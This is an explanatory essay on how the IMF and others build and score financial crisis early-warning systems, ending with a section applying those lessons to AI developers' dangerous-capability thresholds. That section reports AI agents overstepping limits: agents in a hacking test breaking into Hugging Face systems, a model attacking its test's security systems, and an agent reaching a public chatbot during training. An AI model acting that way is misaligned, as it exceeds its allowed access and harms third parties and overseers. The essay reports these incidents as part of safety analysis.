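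Minimizing the sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate is the same as maximizing the Youden index, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It avoids the extreme thresholds that minimizing the noise-to-signal ratio can produce. Because the rule weights the two error rates equally, each missed crisis counts for more when crises are rarer.

Ahuja and his co-authors note that if crises make up 5 percent of the sample, one miss counts as much as 19 false alarms. Under the c/(c + m) rule, that weighting justifies a warning whenever the risk of a crisis is above average. Crises make up about 5 percent of their emerging-market data, which contain 56 sudden stops of capital inflows in 49 countries between 1993 and 2015, or one for every 20 country-years. Staff can choose other weights, and it would be better to base them on an estimate of the harm crises do.

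### From indicators to a country index

Staff typically combine the signals by weighting each one by (1 − z)/z, where z is the minimized sum of the two error rates. They call this a signal-to-noise ratio, but it is not the inverse of the noise-to-signal ratio that Kaminsky used for her composite index. In her results, the real exchange rate had a hit rate of 27 percent and a false-alarm rate of 4 percent, which makes z 0.77 and the weight 0.30. The invented indicator from the first section, with rates of 60 and 20 percent, has a weight of 0.67. Kaminsky's method would reverse the order, giving the real exchange rate a weight of more than 5 and the invented indicator a weight of 3. The IMF's formula penalizes missed crises more heavily and gives a useless indicator a weight of zero.

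Staff then calculate an index for each of five sectors and combine them. The figures below are invented.

| Sector | Sector index | Sector weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Public finances | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Financial | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Households and companies | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Contagion | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Whole country | | | 0.34 |

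The sector weights depend partly on past performance and partly on staff judgment, so judgment affects the result before anyone overrides it. If staff swapped the weights on the external sector and public finances, the country's index would fall from 0.34 to 0.29 with no change in the data.

For advanced economies, staff had too few past crises to set thresholds in this way. They instead used separate models covering house prices, government debt, exchange rates and other risks. Ahuja and his co-authors say there is no natural way to combine these models, so staff relied more on judgment to form an overall view.

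### The country team has the final say

After the model rates a country, the IMF economists who work on that country produce their own rating, and they and the modelers compare the two. *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis* (Robinson 2014), a background paper for the Independent Evaluation Office, reports that the final note to the IMF's management shows both ratings, but that the country team's takes precedence. From early 2013, the IMF used the country teams' judgments more systematically, especially for advanced economies.

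In the summer 2013 round, the two ratings matched in two-thirds of 145 countries. The country teams' ratings were higher in about 24 of the remaining countries and lower in about as many. If teams routinely protected their countries from bad ratings, most of the changes should have been downward. The even split is some evidence against that, but it could also result from teams being lenient with powerful countries and strict with small ones. Robinson doesn't break the changes down by country.

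There appear to be no public data on whether these changes made the ratings more accurate. Checking would require comparing the original and final ratings with later crises, but the IMF does not publish the ratings. Even the Executive Board, which represents member governments, does not receive them, though country teams may share a rating with the government concerned. The IMF does publish an annual paper on the vulnerabilities of low-income countries, by region and type of country, because it considers their ratings less likely to move markets.

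The IMF could run the comparison itself. With about 48 changed ratings in each round and a crisis rate of 5 percent a year, roughly two or three of those countries would have a crisis within a year. A decade of records would contain about 24 such crises, enough to detect a large effect of judgment but not a small one, particularly because crises cluster in time.

### How ministers hear about tail risks

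The Early Warning Exercise relies even more on judgment, because no threshold determines which risks staff present. A group from several IMF departments draws up possible topics from internal work, market contacts and a conference call with leading academics. The group chooses the final topics after consulting the First Deputy Managing Director, who gives the presentation. The draft presentation does not go through the IMF's standard review, and staff often make key choices late to keep it current.

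Each member of the committee may bring only two people, though about 80 people are still in the room. To encourage open discussion, the IMF circulates documents in advance only to designated lead speakers, and nobody takes formal minutes. Robinson found that many officials learned little about the meeting even when their own minister had attended. Very few could name a policy it had influenced directly. One central bank governor asked his staff to follow up on a risk, and one finance minister used an idea in a speech. IMF staff nevertheless thought the meetings had changed some policymakers' views.

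The joint format has also worked less well than the G20 intended. IMF presentations have tended to cover risks near the tail, but they leave out the most extreme ones because staff doubt that discussing them would be useful. The FSB has concentrated on more likely problems, especially unfinished financial reforms. Robinson calls the two presentations consistent but not integrated. An article summarized by Brookings likewise argues that the exercise has not fully gained the benefits of combining the two institutions.

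Until 2012, the IMF and the FSB also agreed on an Early Warning List of key risks, which the Executive Board received before the presentation. The list was the closest thing the exercise had to a record that someone could check against later events, but they dropped it, partly because it took a lot of work and often had little connection to what they presented.

### The models introduced in 2021

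The IMF replaced much of the Vulnerability Exercise's modeling in 2021. *How to Assess Country Risk* (Wiseman, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes the new models, which cover all member countries and predict crises one to two years ahead.

| Type of crisis | Crisis data | Method chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden stop of capital inflows with a sharp fall in growth | 53 emerging markets, 1990–2017 | Signals approach |
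| Exchange market pressure | 192 countries, 1990–2017 | Signals approach for advanced economies; random forests for others |
| Fiscal crisis, such as a default or loss of market access | 188 countries, 1980–2017 | Random forest |
| Banking crisis | 117 countries, 1980–2017 | Balanced random forest |
| Deep or prolonged fall in economic activity | All income groups, 1980–2016 | Random forest |

A balanced random forest grows each tree on a sample with fewer calm years, so that rare crises have more influence on the model. The definition of a crisis is now numerical in every sector, whereas the earlier emerging-market model also relied on a reading of the historical record to decide which events were sudden stops.

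Wiseman and his co-authors chose each method by comparing several on the same data. In their main test, they refitted the models each year to earlier data and checked them on the years that followed. For banking crises, this mostly tested the models on 2008, so the researchers also used cross-validation, leaving out blocks of consecutive years.

Some methods did well in only one of the two tests. A support vector machine predicted banking crises very well in the first test but was nearly useless in the second. A standard logit did poorly in the first test but about as well as the random forest in the second. The random forest ranked second in the first test and first in the second, and this consistency is a better reason to choose it than a win in either test alone. The Bundesbank instead found that logit was best for banking crises, but it used only 15 advanced economies.

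*Predicting Fiscal Crises* (Hellwig, 2021) found that econometric models used in many policy applications could not beat a simple rule of thumb out of sample, but machine learning did significantly better.

The IMF's model, fitted to data up to 2007, gave Greece a 13 percent probability of a fiscal crisis in 2009, which was extremely high for an advanced economy at the time. The crisis came in 2010. Under the c/(c + m) rule, 13 percent would justify a warning for anyone who considers a miss at least seven times as bad as a false alarm. But the estimate used some revised budget figures that were not available in 2009, so an official then might have seen a lower probability.

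### Explaining a risk score

A country team can't sensibly overrule a random forest without knowing why it gave a high score. Wiseman and colleagues use Shapley values, which assign each indicator a share of the difference between a country's score and the average score. Each share is the indicator's average effect on the score across all possible orders of adding the indicators.

Suppose the average crisis risk is 5 percent. High external debt alone raises it to 9 percent, high US interest rates alone raise it to 7 percent, and both together raise it to 17 percent. Debt adds 4 points when counted first and 10 when counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7 points. Interest rates add 2 or 8, so their Shapley value is 5 points. The two values add up to the 12-point difference between the combined risk and the average risk.

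The IMF found an interaction of this kind in its banking crisis model, where external debt adds more risk when real US interest rates are high. When variables interact, Shapley values can mislead a team that treats them as forecasts of how much the risk would fall if a variable returned to normal. In the example, US rates have a Shapley value of 5 points, but the risk would fall by 8 points, from 17 to 9 percent, if they returned to normal.

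Country teams also receive charts comparing their country's data with past crisis and non-crisis cases, and a list of countries that the random forest often grouped with theirs. For Ireland in 2005, the closest matches on banking risk included the United Kingdom, Greece and Spain, which all ran into financial trouble during the global crisis.

The need for explanations affected which model the IMF chose. In emerging markets, RUSBoost, another tree-based method, predicted exchange market pressure best. Staff used the second-best model, a random forest, because their algorithm could not calculate Shapley values for RUSBoost. They lose some accuracy, but Shapley values let them see which indicator raised the score and check whether the underlying figure is wrong.

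### How judgment failed before 2008

The Independent Evaluation Office's 2011 report is the main public evidence on the quality of IMF judgment. It found that the IMF gave "few clear warnings" before the crisis, partly because of "a high degree of groupthink." IMF economists shared the view that market discipline would keep large financial institutions out of serious trouble, and they were reluctant to challenge the better-informed authorities of rich countries.

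Several senior IMF staff told the Independent Evaluation Office that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for conforming assessments that turned out to be wrong. Many economists doubted that management would support them in a dispute with a large country. Other departments usually reviewed reports late in the process, when views were already settled, so their comments changed little. The office considered overt political pressure a minor factor, except possibly where it encouraged staff to censor themselves.

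Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then the IMF's managing director, called the failure to warn a "humbling fact", according to Institutional Investor's *Financial Crisis Post Mortem*. IMF staff said in their formal response (IMF 2011) that they had mentioned many of the weaknesses in the United States and the United Kingdom but misjudged their importance to the financial system as a whole. This was also a failure of judgment, which better data alone would not have fixed.

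The Vulnerability Exercise did not cover advanced economies, so staff had no model rating of those countries to overrule. In the report, the evaluators also criticized economists for relying too heavily on macroeconomic models with only a rudimentary financial sector. The strongest lesson is that people who believed rich countries were safe had little reason to build a system to check them.

The IMF has since tried to encourage dissent. In 2013 it set up a group of more junior staff, who do no other risk work, to look for tail risks that their colleagues had missed. But in a staff survey that year, fewer than 20 percent of junior staff agreed that the IMF had a climate in which employees could challenge the traditional way of doing things.

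### Discretion and secrecy

There is a strong case for letting country teams overrule a model when they have information it lacks. For example, an economist who knew about Thailand's undisclosed forward commitments in early 1997 would have been right to raise a risk rating based on the country's published reserves. Wiseman and colleagues also acknowledge that models fitted to past crises cannot predict one that involves a new kind of shock or spreads in a new way.

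But the people with the most local knowledge also have to maintain a working relationship with the government. One senior staff member told the evaluators that country departments were "unduly captured" by the countries they covered. Showing management both ratings is a useful safeguard, because a team can't lower a rating without management seeing it. This safeguard would be stronger if the IMF also checked which teams' changes had proved right.

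The IMF has good reason to keep its warnings secret. If investors learned that it considered a country vulnerable, they might pull out their money and cause the crisis it had warned about. Officials may also speak more frankly in private. A critic quoted in GlobalCapital's *Early warnings will focus politicians' minds, officials hope* objected that secret warnings prevent markets from correcting themselves. Jonathan Ostry, who led the Early Warning Exercise at the time, agreed that this was a real concern and expected the exercise's findings to appear in the IMF's public reports.

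Many national officials told Robinson that the IMF's systems were a "black box", which made the officials less inclined to act on the results. The IMF published its methods in 2017 and 2021, which helps with this complaint, but outsiders still cannot check how accurate the ratings were. Releasing both sets of ratings after, say, ten years would let them do so with little risk of starting a run. Expecting publication might make some teams more cautious, but it would also give them a reason not to lower a rating without good evidence.

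## Scoring warnings that change what happens

Even if the IMF released its old country ratings, comparing them with later crises would give a fair score only if nobody had acted on them. A government that heeds a correct warning may prevent the crisis, and the usual method then counts the warning as a false alarm. Greece may be an example. In figures that Reinhart and colleagues compiled for January 1996 to June 1997, it had the fourth-highest combined score for currency and banking crises among 20 emerging markets. Greece then devalued its currency in an orderly way. A list of crisis dates would make the warning look wrong, although the devaluation suggests the pressure on the currency was real.

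### How a successful indicator comes to look useless

Suppose a system raises 100 alarms, and a crisis would follow 50 of them if nobody acted. Governments act on all 100 and avert half of the 50 crises. A crisis then follows only 25 alarms, so the measured false-alarm share rises from 50 to 75 percent, even though the system worked as intended. The table adds 900 country-years without an alarm, 45 of which come before a crisis, and a case in which action averts nine crises in ten.

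| | Nobody acts | Action averts half | Action averts nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed by a crisis | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| False-alarm share | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Missed crises | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Hit rate | 53% | 36% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.5% | 8.1% | 10% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.10 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

The indicator's score worsens as governments respond better to its alarms. In the last column, the probability of a crisis is 5 percent whether or not there was an alarm. Kaminsky's rule of dropping any indicator with a noise-to-signal ratio of 1 or more would exclude this one.

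Re-fitting can go wrong even when action is less effective. A policymaker who considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm should warn when the crisis probability is above one-third. An analyst who re-fits the threshold to the middle column finds a probability of 25 percent, which is below one-third, and stops raising the alarm. Governments then stop acting, half of the cases end in a crisis again, and the analyst restores the alarm at the next re-fit. The right threshold depends on the probability of a crisis without action, which is 50 percent throughout but can be observed only when governments don't act.

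The false-alarm share is also a poor guide to whether the alarms were worth having. If a crisis costs 20 percent of a country's annual GDP and each response costs 0.5 percent, 100 responses cost half of annual GDP, while the 25 crises they averted would have cost five times annual GDP.

### The "impossibility theorem"

Some skeptics argue that a reliable crisis model must make its own predictions wrong, because policymakers will use them to prevent crises. *In Defense of Early Warning Signals* (Bussière, 2013) calls this argument the "impossibility theorem" and tries to rebut it. The paper compares the argument to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something.

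Berg and Pattillo had similarly noted in 1999 that a warning system might stop working after publication. They called this a version of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that patterns in past data partly reflect the policies of the time and may change when policy does. For example, a model fitted to years when governments ignored falling reserves measures the danger of falling reserves only under that policy. Berg and Pattillo also observed that policymakers tend to focus on preventing a repeat of the last crisis, so its best-known indicators may be the first to become less useful.

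Bussière replies that the theorem assumes policymakers believe the model and act on it. That belief fades as people forget the last crisis. Few currency crises followed those in Argentina and Turkey in the early 2000s, and many researchers and institutions turned to other work. Governments that believe a warning may still delay. Raising interest rates or borrowing reserves is costly now, while the cost of a crisis can't be seen until it happens. A government without a clear majority may be unable to pass reforms, and one facing an election may postpone them. Bussière and Christian Mulder found in 2000 that elections and political instability had a significant effect when added to a standard crisis model. Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa (2009), in *Anticipating the Next Crisis*, point out that preventive measures are unpopular because many people gain from the risks. For example, homeowners like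 rising house prices, and some borrowers get cheaper loans in foreign currency.

Bussière concedes that political delay does not fully answer the theorem, since a model that governments ignore predicts crises without preventing them. He proposes conditional warnings, which predict a crisis unless the government takes a particular course of action, so a warning is not wrong if the government acts and no crisis comes.

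The theorem also fails if action works only some of the time. In the middle column of the table, governments act on every alarm, yet a crisis is still five times as likely after an alarm as after no alarm.

An indicator's score also depends heavily on whether the policy response changes the indicator itself. If a government rebuilds low reserves, the signal soon stops and the model correctly predicts calm. The first few signals may count as false alarms, but low reserves remain linked to crises. If a regulator instead makes banks hold more capital while credit stays high, the signal may continue for years without a crisis, and each quarter will count as a false alarm.

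The evidence that warnings have prevented the crises they predicted is only suggestive. Bussière reasons that if governments heeded the models, crises would become rarer, the indicators would improve, and the models would fail to explain the crises that still occurred. Emerging economies accumulated reserves in the 2000s, and some countries with large reserves still came under pressure in late 2008. But governments also buy reserves for other reasons, such as holding down their currencies.

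A test by Bussière suggests that one model still worked after it was published. He and Mulder had published it in 1999, and it helped shape the IMF's advice on reserves. The model predicts pressure on a currency from the current account, past appreciation and short-term debt relative to reserves. Bussière applied it unchanged to 19 countries for September to December 2008. The correlation between predicted and actual pressure was about 0.6, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.42, significant only at the 10 percent level. This result is less surprising if governments responded mainly by building reserves, because reserves are one of the model's variables.

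### When the alarm causes the crisis

A public warning might also start the run it predicts. In a country already in the "zone of vulnerability", it could persuade enough investors to sell at once for an attack on the currency to succeed. Berg and Pattillo note that investors focusing on one variable could set off a crisis that might not otherwise have happened.

The score then moves in the opposite direction. Suppose nobody acts to prevent a crisis after the 100 alarms, but publishing them causes runs in 10 of the 50 countries that would otherwise have escaped one. A crisis now follows 60 alarms. The 10 crises that the alarms caused make the system look more accurate, because they lower the false-alarm share from 50 to 40 percent.

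Bussière gives no example of a model's alarm starting a run, and he doubts that investors follow such models closely enough for that to happen. If self-fulfilling alarms were common, models should have predicted new crises much better than they have. Kaminsky found that currency crises mostly erupt in fragile economies, so an alarm alone is unlikely to bring down a sound one. An alarm could still push a fragile economy into a crisis it would otherwise have avoided.

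When the EU was creating the European Systemic Risk Board, it said that the decision to publish a warning would be made case by case, because a warning might frighten markets. Keeping results confidential, as the IMF does with its country ratings, reduces this risk. But Bussière points out that they can leak, or another analyst can replicate the model and publish them. He suggests publishing results frequently so that markets and governments adjust gradually. Researchers could then also study the effect of warnings more easily, by checking how markets moved after each release.

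### Estimating what would have happened

To score a heeded warning, researchers need to estimate how likely a crisis was without the response. They can start with a log, kept at the time, of every alarm and the government's response. *The Interaction Between Domestic Monetary Policy and Macroprudential Policy in Israel* (2025) gives the dates of 13 macroprudential measures (rules meant to protect the financial system as a whole) that Israel imposed between 2003 and 2015, eight of which concerned housing. The study relates such measures to credit growth at seven banks. A log for scoring warnings would also need to show which indicators were beyond their thresholds at each date, and which alarms led to no action.

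With such a log, researchers could compare similar alarms with and without a response. Suppose governments act on 60 of 100 alarms, and a crisis follows 15 of those 60 and 20 of the other 40. If the two groups were otherwise alike, half of the 60 would also have ended in a crisis without action, so action averted about 15 crises. Counting those 15 alarms as correct lowers the false-alarm share from 65 to 50 percent.

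But the two groups are unlikely to be alike. The comparison will understate the benefit of acting if governments act mainly when the danger is greatest, and overstate it if competent governments are both more likely to act and less likely to have crises anyway. Researchers could instead compare alarms shortly before elections, when governments tend to delay, with those shortly after. Election dates often have little to do with the strength of an alarm, but elections can also unsettle investors, so delay might not explain the whole difference.

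Crises are so rare that such comparisons could take decades, so researchers often study intermediate outcomes instead. Credit growth is a natural choice because crises tend to follow rapid credit growth (Peydró, 2016). *Capital Flows and the Stabilizing Role of Macroprudential Policies in CESEE* (2020) found that in most of the Central, Eastern and Southeastern European countries it covered, private credit growth fell within a year of a tightening.

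Belkhir, Ben Naceur and colleagues (2022) warn in *Macroprudential Policies, Economic Growth and Banking Crises* that slower credit growth does not prove that a crisis has become less likely. Slower credit growth can also be the wrong outcome to measure. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis note that any slowing of the boom is only a side benefit of the countercyclical capital buffer. Researchers should therefore judge a warning that led to a higher buffer by bank losses and lending in the bust. If banks survive a crisis because of the extra capital, the warning was a success.

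Researchers can also correct the score with estimates of how far macroprudential measures reduce crisis risk. Using data on 121 countries from 2000 to 2017, Belkhir and his co-authors estimated that a one-unit increase in an index of such measures lowered the probability of a banking crisis by 7.29 percentage points on average. It also lowered economic growth by 0.24 points, which makes a crisis more likely, but the direct benefit was larger. If governments had responded to each of 100 alarms with a one-unit increase and 25 crises had followed, about 32 would have occurred without action. The corrected false-alarm share would be 68 percent instead of 75.

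That correction is very rough. With about three banking crises a year worldwide, a typical country's chance of one starting in a given year is around 2 percent, so it cannot fall by 7 points. The estimate may mainly reflect riskier countries, or years when a crisis was already under way. The effect also varies by tool. Mugrabi, Belkhir and colleagues studied banks in 47 countries and found that several tools, including the countercyclical buffer, reduced systemic risk more where the central bank targeted inflation, while loan restrictions seemed to reduce it less.

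Other evidence points in the same direction but does not settle the size of the effect. Cardot-Martin, Labondance and Refait-Alexandre (2021), in *Capital ratios and banking crises in the European Union*, found that higher bank capital ratios were associated with a lower probability of crisis between 1998 and 2017. *Preventing Financial Disasters* (2023) says there is still limited evidence that prudential regulation prevents crises. Anyone correcting a score should therefore try a range of effect sizes, including zero.

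### Excusing every false alarm

These corrections are open to abuse, because the owner of a bad model can claim that every false alarm prevented a crisis, and the absence of a crisis can't show whether the claim is true. *Banking Panics as Endogenous Disasters and the Welfare Gains from Macroprudential Policy* (Gertler, Kiyotaki and Prestipino, 2020) models credit booms that begin with optimism about future returns. Such a boom ends well if the optimism proves right, but leaves banks vulnerable to a panic if it proves mistaken. A regulator who stops the boom early may never learn which would have happened. Some false alarms therefore lead regulators to stop good booms, and these should be counted as losses.

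A long period without a crisis is also weak evidence that preventive measures worked. *Prevention of Banking Crises in Advanced Economies With Macroprudential and Fiscal Measures* credits South Korea's limits on borrowers with helping to prevent a banking crisis since 1999. But a country with a 2 percent annual risk of a crisis would have a 67 percent chance of avoiding one for 20 years even if it did nothing.

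An institution that claims to have prevented a crisis should at least name a response that was early and strong enough to matter. Berg and Pattillo's test on 1995–96 produced 52 false alarms at the 25 percent cutoff, but they calculated those alarms years later, so no government could have heeded them. The number of crises an institution claims to have prevented should also fit the estimated effect of acting on alarms. In the example with 60 heeded alarms, no crisis followed 45 of them, but the comparison with unheeded alarms supports a claim of only about 15 prevented crises.

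An institution also cannot use prevention to excuse missed crises, of which there are 45 in every column of the first table. It can make its claims testable by stating with each alarm how likely a crisis is with and without action. If it repeatedly puts the risk without action at 50 percent, but a crisis follows only 10 percent of the alarms that governments ignore, the alarms they heeded probably did not prevent many crises.

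## What the record suggests for thresholds on dangerous AI capabilities

AI developers also have to decide when to raise an alarm. A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which a developer or regulator has said it will require stronger safeguards. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and use the results as indicators. Missing such an ability could let someone use the model to do great harm, while a false alarm needlessly holds back a useful product. Past financial crises show how warning thresholds go wrong, but any lesson for AI is an inference by analogy, and the crises are not evidence of how dangerous an AI model is.

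### How three developers set their thresholds

According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the AI evaluation organization METR, most developers' policies describe dangerous levels of capability and call for comparing test results with them. The policies differ in how precisely they define those levels and how much notice they are meant to give.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its two most important levels are High and, above it, Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’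 Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to a financial early warning system. Its critical capability levels are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. Its tracked capability levels cover significant risks that may appear earlier. The company also sets alert thresholds, which flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The time between assessments therefore acts as the signal window. In the framework's first version, Google DeepMind (2024) already planned to test models often enough to have notice before they became dangerous.

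The faster models improve, the further an alert threshold needs to be below the level of concern. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), one OpenAI model scored 27 percent on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and another scored 76 percent in November, a gain of 49 points in three months. If a score of 90 were dangerous and the developer ran the test every three months, the alert threshold could be no higher than 41, because a developer whose best model scored 45 might have one that scored 94 by the next test.

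Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to choose such a margin. An earlier version of its policy called for a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that its tests in one area did not establish this buffer. Its methods could not confidently predict the effect of more scale, so it relied on rough predictions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, does not specify the tests in advance. The company explains that AI is changing too fast for it to describe in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. The policy has four thresholds:

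- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, or CB-2
- being able to carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, in a setting where people rely heavily on the system
- automating the work of large research teams, or dramatically speeding it up

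The threshold for automated research is the most precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible reason.

### "Cannot rule out" as an alarm

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI isolated the testing environments, monitored Astra for risky actions and paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could also delay the release. On August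 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as "preliminary".

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1, the company had enough evidence to place Astra at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

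Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a developer raises the alarm unless the evidence shows that a model is safe. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which the developer raises the alarm only when the evidence shows that the model is dangerous. If the tests are useless, the "cannot rule out" rule always produces an alarm and the usual rule never does. Which rule is better depends on how much harm false alarms and missed dangers do.

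If OpenAI had waited for the evidence it had in September, its alarms would have been more reliable, but this one would have come 25 days later, and some of the new controls might have too. Kaminsky and her co-authors made the same trade-off when they chose thresholds by the lowest noise-to-signal ratio.

Anthropic had already used such a rule in 2025. Its *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse. Treating a model as having a capability is a precaution, since the model might not have it.

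Anthropic also judged the risk of Opus 5 acting against its developers' intentions to be very low, partly because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This reasoning is sensible, but it makes the second assessment depend on the first. If Anthropic underestimated the risk from Fable 5, it probably underestimated the risk from Opus 5 too. A series of reassuring assessments linked in this way may therefore provide little more evidence than a single assessment.

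Ruling out a capability also becomes harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, OpenAI told Axios in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity.

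Neither precaution depends on a warning, so both resemble the positive neutral buffer that some bank regulators adopted after the pandemic. If a test can no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones and the precaution imposes little burden, the developer should take it every time.

### Defining the dangerous event

Capability thresholds are more like the narrative lists of banking crises than the formulas for currency crises. OpenAI's definition of Critical uses the word "many" for the number of systems without giving a figure. The expert-led tests in *Path to Astra* covered a browser and an operating system, and it takes judgment to decide whether those are enough to represent "many" systems. OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence together.

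Definitions can also change, as when Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing its leading specialist might cross the old threshold and not the new one. Anthropic could show how much the change matters by rating the same models under both definitions, much as Edison tested her indicators on two sets of crisis dates.

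Whether an alarm was right also depends on the event it was meant to predict. OpenAI's August alarm was correct, by the company's later assessment, if the event is a model having a dangerous ability, but if the event is a catastrophe, the alarm will look false for as long as the safeguards work.

A finance ministry that acts on a warning can't find out what would have happened otherwise, but an AI developer can put safeguards around a model and still test it without them. OpenAI, for example, measured Astra's hacking abilities with the less restricted access it planned for people who defend computer systems, because the default version would have refused some of the tasks. Developers can therefore take precautions and still learn whether a model has a dangerous ability, though not whether that ability would have led to harm without the precautions.

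### Tests built around one incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* describes a test that OpenAI then built from the hardest tasks in that evaluation to measure whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also tested its safeguards retrospectively and concluded that those in its products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

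Both results are close to in-sample fits, since OpenAI already knew how the break-in happened. IMF researchers had the same advantage when they added short-term debt to their currency crisis model after the Asian crisis. The results show that OpenAI learned from the incident, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds of incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised six days after release, cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes another incident, in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. A test modeled on the Hugging Face break-in might not have covered that route.

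### What the cost rule can settle

The table applies the c/(c + m) rule to three cost ratios. Its last column gives the number of catastrophe-free releases needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk per release is below the threshold.

| A miss costs as much as | Take the precaution if the risk exceeds | Harmless releases to show a lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 false alarms | 10% | 29 |
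| 99 false alarms | 1% | 299 |
| 999 false alarms | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The last column gives the n that solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, where q is the threshold. This calculation assumes that every release carries the same risk and that the developer takes no precautions. Neither assumption is realistic, because new models are more capable than old ones and developers do take precautions. Kaminsky could count how often a crisis had followed each value of her index, but no developer can do this for AI catastrophes.

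A developer could instead estimate the probability that the model has the dangerous ability and the probability that this ability would lead to a catastrophe without the precaution. If the first is 30 percent and the second is 2 percent, the combined risk is 0.6 percent, which justifies the precaution only in the last row of the table.

The 2 percent is mostly guesswork, however. If experts' estimates range from 0.1 to 10 percent, the combined risk is between 0.03 and 3 percent. Someone who considers a miss as bad as nine false alarms can still decide against the precaution, because even 3 percent is below the 10 percent threshold. With either of the higher ratios, the decision depends on which expert is right.

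The rule does at least separate disagreements about losses from disagreements about probabilities. Better tests can narrow the range of probabilities, but they cannot determine how bad a catastrophe would be compared with a delayed product. The developer is not the best judge of that either, because it bears much of the loss from a delay, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore set the threshold too high, as a central bank may do if it gets more blame for false alarms than for missed crises.

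Both companies accept part of this argument. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities and said that society should decide what those limits are. They did not specify who would enforce them.

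### Why AI indicators are harder to use

A test can't distinguish between models that get every answer right. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, so no threshold on that test could separate it from a more dangerous successor. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had reached the top of the scale on many tests. The company's conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low therefore involved judgment calls. The credit-to-GDP gap does not have this problem, because credit can always grow further.

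Developers can write harder tests, but they lose the comparison with earlier models, and a new test may be small. If a model exploited 10 of the 20 flaws in OpenAI's replacement test, its success rate on similar flaws could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. Repeating the test on the same 20 flaws would not narrow this range much, just as more months of data do not make up for a shortage of crises.

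OpenAI has proposed a measure with no such obvious ceiling. According to InfoCom, the company wants to base its limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Anyone with the credit and GDP figures can recalculate the credit gap, but outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity values because these come from its internal code. Perplexity is also less directly related to any specific danger than a hacking test is.

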